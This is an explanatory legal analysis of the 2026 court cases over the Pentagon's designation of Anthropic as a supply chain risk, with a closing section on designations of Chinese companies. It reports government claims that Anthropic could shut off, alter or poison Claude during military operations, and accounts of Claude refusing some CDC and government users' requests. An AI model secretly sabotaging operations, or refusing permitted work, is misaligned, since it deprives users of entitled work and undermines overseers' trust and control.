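American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

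That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

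The Pentagon argued that a private vendor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. That understandably worried people who plan military operations. Lin wrote in March that this policy dispute was not for her to settle.

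Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

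At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday, 3 March.

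Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Its finance chief estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and granted summary judgment on 27 August, which a judge can do without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. Anthropic also challenged a parallel designation under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation in September.

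| Measure | What it did | Why Lin ruled against it in August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's post | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Retaliation and lack of due process |
| Hegseth's post | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | No statutory power, retaliation and lack of due process |
| Designation of 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Outside the statute, flawed procedure, arbitrary reasoning, retaliation and lack of due process |

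### The limits of section 3252

Section 3252 comes from a provision that Congress enacted after a 2010 Senate report warned that suppliers in a globalised technology industry might put counterfeit or malicious code into military networks. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

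The power covers technology that the Pentagon or its contractors buy to include in those systems. It does not cover other agencies, or equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. In March the government's lawyer agreed that a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). This concession is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a tampered model could also write faulty code.

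The Secretary can act without warning the supplier, so most of the safeguards are within the government. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, in addition to the written finding and the report to Congress on less intrusive measures.

Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic went far beyond this. It would have applied to a caterer that supplied an army base and used Claude to answer customers' emails. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. In March its lawyer said the announcement had no legal effect. When Lin asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer said he did not know. But the government would not agree to an injunction against the ban and said it was still assessing the situation.

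Lin treated the announcement as a final decision that a court could review. Hegseth had called it final and effective immediately, and law firms had advised military contractors to review their use of Anthropic's products. She also noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Under her reasoning, an official who announces a restriction he has no power to impose cannot avoid review by later saying that nobody should have taken it literally.

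### How Claude compared with other "black box" models

The designation itself was harder to dismiss, because section 3252 gives the Secretary real power over the suppliers of sensitive systems. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that a hostile company controlled. He wrote that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation, or poison its training data to make it do something harmful. Any of these risks, if real, would be a good reason to remove Claude.

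Anthropic answered with evidence that it had no access to Claude after delivery. The installed model does not change on its own, and the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. On 17 March Michael had declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

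The government's remaining technical argument was that a future version of Claude might contain a hidden defect that tests would miss. This is a serious worry because nobody can fully check a large model by inspecting it, but it also applies to the models the Pentagon might buy instead. In March, Lin had noticed that officials never explained why Claude's updates were more dangerous than those of other AI or ordinary software. In her August opinion, she wrote that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Later in the opinion, she wrote more narrowly that the government did not claim that any technological capability unique to Anthropic had driven its assessment.

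The government therefore relied on trust. At its strongest, the argument was that a seller's character matters more when the buyer cannot inspect the product properly. Two models may be equally opaque, but the Pentagon could reasonably prefer the one whose maker it believed would not interfere. Anthropic had strong moral views about how the military should use Claude, and had refused to give way on two of them. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Courts usually let defense officials judge whether such a company might act on its views.

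Lin accepted that the Pentagon might distrust Anthropic, but found nothing linking that distrust to sabotage. She read section 3252 as covering hidden acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The executive who asked about the operation had taken no further action, and before the designation Amodei had told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that anyone at the CDC suspected malice.

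Lin wrote that, without a technical difference, the only thing that set Anthropic apart was that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the Pentagon's terms. Because every rival carried the same technical risk, that risk could not explain why officials had excluded only Anthropic, and the remaining explanation was closely tied to the company's speech. Lin could make this comparison without relying on the like-cases rule or holding that the Pentagon must exclude every opaque model if it excludes one.

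Anthropic's own history supported the same conclusion, since its contracts had contained the two restrictions while the Pentagon was vetting and praising the company. The Pentagon could answer that Anthropic's rivals also differed in that, according to Hegseth, they had never raised such concerns. That is a good reason to buy from them, but it is little help in judging whether Anthropic would secretly tamper with its product, which is the test under the statute.

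The government might have won with different evidence. It had begun auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious changes, and a suspicious result would have given it a reason that did not apply to other developers, but it reported no such result. In March Lin left open whether an American company can be an "adversary", and her August ruling does not depend on the answer. On her reading, a well-supported fear that an American developer was planning sabotage might still satisfy section 3252.

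### Missing steps and signs of pretext

The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law required. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not available, but the record contained no discussion of any. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion that the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the intelligence under secretary. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation. But the Pentagon had not changed its regulation, and he did not say that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

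The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth would have decided the same way. Lin replied that Hegseth might have decided differently if he had been better informed. An obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. The government answered that this would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, a fair point that Michael had not made in his memo. Lin also cited a rule that restricts subcontracts with companies the government has debarred from its contracts. That rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include ordinary versions of Claude, so the argument about subcontractors may have been better than she allowed, but officials still had to consider that argument before they acted.

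Lin found the Pentagon's reasoning arbitrary because its explanation contradicted the evidence and ignored less intrusive measures. She also found the explanation to be a pretext. The government relied on a 2022 Supreme Court decision that allows officials to start with a preferred outcome. In that case, however, the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had studied before. Here, Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael's memo followed on Monday and the formal designation on Tuesday. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a contractor's preliminary report, which did not identify the risks the Pentagon relied on.

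The officials' other actions did not fit their stated fear either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". A contract would offer little protection against a company willing to sabotage its own product. The government could say that Michael was trying to resolve the danger by agreement, which would make sense if the danger was that Anthropic's terms might obstruct a lawful operation, because new terms would remove it.

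Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is more ambiguous than Lin thought. A product can be valuable even if its maker is unreliable, and the government might want to take control of it for that reason. But using the Act would have kept the Pentagon dependent on Anthropic for new versions of Claude, which the Pentagon later said were the source of the danger. From April, the White House and other agencies were also talking with Anthropic about using Mythos for cybersecurity, and the government submitted no evidence explaining why it would do so with a suspected saboteur.

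To prove pretext, Anthropic could rely mostly on dates, public posts and the government's own memo, whereas the challengers in the census case had needed thousands of pages of internal documents. Lin admitted Michael's email, which was outside the official record, as further evidence of bad faith, but wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

### Retaliation

The retaliation claim depended on whether officials had punished Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to sign. The government argued that rejecting a contract term is conduct, not speech. It added that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after his public statements. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this account, because he tied the designation to the contract, not to anything Amodei might say.

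Lin rejected this account. Officials had announced the measures the day after Amodei's public statement, and she thought the continued talks showed that they objected to the publicity, not to the company's private position. Their own statements also supported Anthropic's case. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" through the press. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was public. Since Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if the company had refused in private.

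The government weakened its case by changing its position. In March its lawyers argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the clause. In the summer they wrote that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing. That reads a lot into one sentence, because Anthropic's refusal could have been what made officials suspicious. But the government could not easily maintain both that signing would have been enough and that it feared Anthropic would sabotage Claude regardless of the contract.

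The government also asked for the extra latitude that courts give it as a buyer. Lin refused, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond managing a contract. She would have ruled the same way under the looser test, which weighs the government's needs against the speech. She found the case different from a recent Ninth Circuit decision about federal employees' unions, in which hostile remarks appeared only in talking points accompanying an executive order, and the order itself had a legitimate basis in national security. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the announcements themselves, and Lin found no comparable security reason for such broad measures.

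### Due process

Anthropic's right to notice depended on what it had lost. Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The company knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the facts behind the designation only after suing. The letter of 4 March gave it 30 days to appeal but did not include the claims it had to rebut.

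Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude works. With earlier notice, Anthropic could have corrected that mistake by explaining that it has no access to an installed model. The government replied that the company could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Lin agreed that this can be enough in an emergency, but saw no sign of one. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for about a year, planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months, and could decide for itself when to install a new version.

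Secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, since the government later filed the entire record publicly. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required notice before the Pentagon labelled Hesai a Chinese military company. She did not hold that every supplier must get a hearing before an exclusion under section 3252. Some have no constitutional right to one because they are foreign, and sometimes the danger is urgent.

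### What the government won and what it may still do

The government won outright on one of Anthropic's five claims, which was that the president had exceeded his powers by ordering every agency to stop using the company's products. Lin applied the Supreme Court's rule from *Dalton* that exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked constitutional authority of his own. The win made little practical difference, because Lin had already found the same order retaliatory.

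Anthropic also brought a claim under a section of the APA that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. It won this claim against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five others, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Anthropic lost every claim against the National Endowment for the Arts and a few other bodies because there was no evidence that they had carried out the orders.

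The Pentagon remains free to replace Claude, and nobody disputed this. In March, Lin set Anthropic's bond at only $100 because her injunction did not require the government to buy anything. Officials can choose a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses", and they can end Anthropic's contracts if they follow the ordinary rules and do not do it to punish speech. If they had done this early and quietly, Anthropic would have had much less to challenge, and the Pentagon would have resolved most of its stated concern about control over operations.

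In August, Lin decided to cancel the designation and issue a permanent injunction. The government had asked her to leave the designation in force while officials corrected any errors. She refused because the problem was substantive as well as procedural, and because five months under the preliminary injunction had produced no evidence of harm to national security. She also denied the government's request for a seven-day delay.

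The Justice Department had already appealed the March injunction, filing its notice on 2 April, as Tillman (2026) reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and the Ninth Circuit later paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled on the related designation. That appeal now matters less because a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one, and the government would have to challenge the August judgment to undo the permanent injunction.

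The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not be final either. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decision, but government lawyers would certainly cite it in any appeal from Lin's judgment if it favoured their side.

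## How the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in place after Anthropic's victory in California because Hegseth had invoked two statutes on 3 March, and Judge Lin could review his use of only one, section 3252. The other, section 4713 of Title 41, requires suppliers to bring challenges directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic petitioned that court on 9 March and two days later asked it to suspend the exclusion. The court refused on 8 April, less than two weeks after Lin had blocked the section 3252 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict.

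On 25 September a three-judge panel ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the Changji Esquel decision, wrote the opinion. Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Outsiders had filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who in June found the Commerce Department's authority over Fable 5 at least plausible.

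### The steps in section 4713

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency keep a supplier's information technology out of the agency's systems. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained, the normal procedure has four steps:

1. The agency head notifies the supplier and gives it an opportunity to respond.
2. The agency head finds in writing that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce supply chain risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The finding must also specify which kinds of action the agency may take.
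3. The agency takes those actions. It can refuse contracts with the supplier and stop contractors from using the supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work.
4. The supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit. No trial court hears the case first.

The agency head can postpone the first step if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must then give notice as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem. Hegseth used this exception. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) said in its opening brief that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. It then responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

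A Lawfare article written before either ruling described procedure as the key difference between the two statutes, since section 4713, the 2018 law, normally gives a company 30 days' notice. Hegseth's February announcement looked like a section 3252 designation because it took effect immediately and did not mention a chance to respond. However, he could act just as quickly under section 4713 by claiming urgency.

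### Why built-in restrictions counted as a risk

The main dispute was over the definition of supply chain risk, which has two lists of verbs. The first describes what "any person" might do to a product at any stage from design to retirement: "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate". The second describes the result, which is to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or the information on it.

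Anthropic argued that the definition covers only suppliers that mean harm, because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Katsas disagreed. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a customer's request manipulates the model's design to deny a use. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

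The text supports arguments on both sides. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one verb, and the word would be redundant if every verb on the list already implied malice. A company can also extract data for ordinary commercial reasons. But lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "or otherwise manipulate", in light of the specific items before it, and a published usage policy is not much like sabotage.

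Because Katsas did not need to ask whether anyone had acted in bad faith, the Pentagon's evidence was much stronger than it had been in California. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from performing tasks that government users requested. The third piece of evidence was the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left officials unsure that the model would perform as needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Media reports in the record described Anthropic as raising concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote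 that it had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

Anthropic repeated that it has no back door or remote kill switch for an installed model. The same argument had badly damaged the Pentagon's case before Lin, but Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour again each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because AI models go out of date within months and a buyer who keeps using Claude will depend on what Anthropic decides to train into the next version.

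The problem is that the definition now covers a lot of other training. Anthropic also trains Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. This would count as manipulating the product to deny a use, and so would the refusals that other developers train into their models. Officials must separately find that exclusion is necessary for national security, which protects those developers. But Katsas gave the Pentagon "more deference" than usual on such questions, so the main limit on the power is the judgement of the official who uses it.

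The finding on less intrusive measures provides little extra protection. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. That concern is sensible for an organisation as large as the Pentagon, but a complete ban is nearly always simpler to run than a partial one, so an agency could make the same argument about almost any product.

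### The missing comparison with other models

Katsas did not compare Claude with any other AI model when he summarised his reasons, and Bot Mutiny does not report a comparison elsewhere in the opinion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried at the hearing in May that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally to the models that the Pentagon would use instead. Both judges also suggested that the government's distrust of Anthropic helped justify its view of the risk.

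The restrictions that Anthropic admitted building are a better ground for excluding Claude than unpredictability, because they come closer to a real difference between suppliers. Hegseth wanted the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the government can argue that it made the same demand of every developer and excluded the one that refused. That would probably count as a relevant distinction under the like-cases rule.

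The answer is still incomplete because the clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose but does not remove the refusals that a developer has trained into it. A rival could sign the clause and deliver a model that refused some of the same requests. To know whether Claude carried more risk than its replacement, a court would need to know how often the other models had refused government users.

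Under Katsas's reading of the statute, Anthropic might have lost anyway, since Claude can present a risk even if other models do too. The comparison with other models matters more to the speech claim, where Lin had used it as evidence of motive.

### Late notice and the refused contract term

Anthropic argued that nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping advance notice. Katsas held that any mistake on this point was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had answered it, and Hegseth had still refused to change his mind. The company could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had "already mounted a failed challenge".

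A practical argument for this is that if the court had sent the case back for a hearing, Anthropic would have made arguments that Hegseth had already rejected. But a supplier has the best chance of persuading an official before he publicly announces his decision. If a later refusal always makes the error harmless, an agency has little reason to give advance notice to any supplier it has already decided to exclude.

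The due process claim failed for a similar reason. Katsas found that the Pentagon could act first because it needed to move quickly, and that it then promptly explained itself and gave Anthropic a fair opportunity to respond.

Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that this advocacy, including the company's "support for greater governmental regulation," had played no part in the exclusion. In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential. Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports this view, since Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by accepting the term.

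But in the California case, Lin had looked mainly at the company's public explanation of why it was rejecting the Pentagon's terms, which was more recent and more pointed than its support for regulation. Officials could have tolerated years of campaigning for AI safety and still been furious about that explanation.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson had criticised the designation at the hearing, and her dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute. She applied the same rules of interpretation as Katsas, drew on the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". Because "manipulate" appeared alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she read it to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, and in her view the law did not cover a contractor's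 "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked.

She also pointed out that the majority's reading fits oddly with the statute, which concerns the *risk* that someone may manipulate a product. If enforcing a contract's restrictions counts as manipulation, then a company willing and able to enforce them presents a certainty rather than a risk. The majority could answer that a certain interruption is worse than a possible one, but "risk" is still a strange word for something a supplier has promised in writing to do.

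Her most practical objection was that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". For example, a satellite company might sell photographs to the Pentagon under a licence that forbids using them to choose targets for air strikes. Until now, the Pentagon could negotiate, pay more or buy elsewhere. On the majority's reading, it may also be able to threaten the company with exclusion if the photographs count as covered technology and an official finds the restriction dangerous enough.

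Katsas's position has a practical advantage. A soldier whose software refuses a lawful order has the same problem whether the manufacturer acted from malice or from principle. Ending Anthropic's contracts would not have solved that problem, because other contractors could still have built Claude into their products. Section 4713 addresses this by covering subcontracts. It is harder to tell whether Congress meant officials to use that power over terms a company states openly, and Henderson's reading fits the phrase "supply chain risk" better.

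### Where the two courts disagree

The two Pentagon rulings arose from the same negotiations and largely the same evidence, but parts of them are compatible.

| Issue | Lin, section 3252 | Katsas, section 4713 | Source of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct the statute covers | Hidden acts such as hacking | Open restrictions too, whatever the motive | Mostly the wording |
| Measures under review | A ban across the government, a boycott by contractors and a designation | One designation | The scope of each case |
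| Less intrusive measures | The record did not discuss any | A clean break was reasonable | Disagreement about what an agency must explain |
| Notice after the decision | Inadequate, since there was no emergency | Adequate, since the Pentagon needed to move quickly | Disagreement about due process |
| Reason for the exclusion | Largely Anthropic's speech | Its refusal of a contract term | Disagreement about motive |

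Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition than section 4713. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary" and to subverting a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person" and to manipulating a product. This difference also helps explain why the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that "the record is slim" while Katsas found "ample support". The evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude was thin, but nobody doubted that the company restricted what Claude would do.

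The wording may not explain as much as Katsas suggested. Both definitions include sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and Henderson read section 4713 much as Lin had read section 3252. "Any person" clearly widens who can pose a risk to include, for example, a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, but that does not necessarily mean Congress also dropped the requirement of underhand conduct.

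The measures before Lin were also much broader, since they included President Trump's order to every agency and the boycott that Hegseth had no power to impose. When officials go well beyond their legal powers, a judge has more reason to suspect that they are punishing someone. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, reviewed a designation that rested on a statute and concerned only the Pentagon's supply chain.

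That cannot account for the whole disagreement about motive, however. Lin found that the section 3252 designation was itself retaliatory, separately from the broader measures. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying on the same memo by Michael. Anger at Anthropic's public statements seems unlikely to have driven one designation without affecting the other, so one of the courts has probably misjudged the evidence. Deference does not resolve this either, because although defense officials know more than judges about military risks, judges routinely decide why an official acted.

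The due process rulings conflict just as directly, because the Constitution's requirements do not depend on which procurement statute the Pentagon cites. Lin saw no emergency, while Katsas thought the Pentagon had to move quickly. Officials could reasonably want to immediately stop contractors from installing more copies of Claude, even if removing the existing ones took 180 days. But they had been talking to Anthropic all that week, and could have told the company their factual claims and given it a few days to reply.

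The rulings are closer on less intrusive measures. Lin faulted Hegseth for not discussing any, while Katsas gave a plausible reason why a narrower ban would have been hard to run. Under *Chenery*, that reason can support the ban only if Hegseth himself relied on it.

The Pentagon needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out. If the September ruling stands, officials who want to exclude another American developer will have good reason to use section 4713 alone, because it has the broader definition and keeps the case away from trial judges like Lin. Its main disadvantage was the duty to give notice first, and the ruling has made that duty easier to avoid.

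### Reactions and the petition for rehearing

The ruling alarmed companies that sell technology to the government. CCIA argued that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement" and left commercial firms unsure which of their ordinary terms might get them excluded. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* raises the possibility that contractors will be more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon. That may happen, but Katsas held that the refusal itself led to the exclusion, so silence would not have helped Anthropic. The ruling puts more direct pressure on companies to accept the Pentagon's terms than to keep quiet about disputes.

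Supporters of the Pentagon put more weight on the needs of military planners. In August, Thayer (2026), the lawyer behind the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon, criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for discounting the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that citing national security should not end judicial review. After the September decision, Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on a conservative legal blog, that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

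Few of Anthropic's defenders would dispute that last sentence. Lin had also said that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The dispute is over whether the Pentagon may also label Anthropic a security risk, which damages its reputation and bars it from other contractors' work for the Pentagon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

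- The majority gave the Secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required by citing urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- The court's earlier decisions require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to dispense with it. Anthropic says it received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.
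- The majority overlooked the Pentagon's own words on motive. Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's "defective altruism" and "ideology", as well as its rhetoric.

The comparison with terrorist organisations has support in the court's own precedents. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department must normally notify an organisation with property in the United States, and let it respond, before designating it. This may be Anthropic's best argument for rehearing, because it lets Anthropic claim that the panel departed from those precedents and does not depend on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic also cited the conflict with Lin's ruling. That argument is stronger on retaliation, where both courts were assessing the motives of the same officials, than on the statute, where Katsas could point to different wording.

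The petition was still pending in late November. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive. This is limited evidence because appeals courts turn down most such requests, but the questions here affect every company that sells software to the government. Even if the full court takes the case, the exclusion will probably stay in force while the judges consider it, unless they grant the suspension the court refused in April.

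## Designations of single Chinese companies

Judge Lin's ruling on Claude relied partly on a case about a Chinese company that the Pentagon had publicly labelled a security threat. Several such companies have sued, and their cases are a good guide to how much evidence the government needs, and how much warning it must give, before it restricts one company by name.

In 1998, Congress told the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States, but the Pentagon published no list until June 2020. That November, President Trump barred Americans from buying shares in the listed companies. In 2021, Congress created the present list under section 1260H of that year's defense act, and the Pentagon must update it annually. Listed companies can still sell to the American public, but they cannot get contracts from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, or certain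 Energy Department funding. Many private customers also avoid them. The June 2026 update added dozens of companies, including some in AI, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026).

### The two facts about Xiaomi

The Pentagon listed Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, on 14 January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term. It explained the decision only after Xiaomi sued, in a two-page memo. The memo relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern warfare, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".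 The Pentagon attributed the award to a ministry that helps manage "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian companies support its armed forces.

Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing on 12 March, three days before the investment ban was due to start. The memo justifying the listing misquoted the statute, leaving out a requirement of ownership or control, and never explained how the two facts it cited showed that Xiaomi met the legal test. The government argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the Chinese military because the word can mean a close association or a common purpose. Contreras held that the word meant common ownership or control, as it does in the Pentagon's regulations, and nobody claimed that the Chinese state owned or controlled Xiaomi.

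The judge also found the evidence insufficient. 5G and AI were becoming standard in smartphones, so a company that refused to develop them would soon have had nothing to sell. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received Lei's award since 2004, including the makers of infant formula and a well-known chili sauce. The government's lawyer conceded that he could not identify any technology Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state.

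The Pentagon agreed on 11 May to take Xiaomi off the list, according to the legal alert *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021). The Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* describes how the same court also blocked the listing of Luokung, another Chinese technology company, on similar grounds that spring.

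### How much evidence is enough

Xiaomi's argument about ownership would probably fail today because current law treats a company as affiliated with the Chinese military if the two are "in close formal or informal association". But a company can still win by showing that the Pentagon's claims are not supported by the sources it cites. WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, won this way in August 2026.

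In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Pentagon's listing of WuXi while the case continues. He accepted that courts must be "extremely deferential" on national security, but he would not defer to a misreading. The Pentagon had reported that a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund. That figure was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi, which WuXi calculated had bought about 0.001% of the company. The Pentagon also said that WuXi had conducted drug studies in partnership with universities and a hospital linked to the Chinese military, but its source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The ruling left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again for reasons that fit the evidence.

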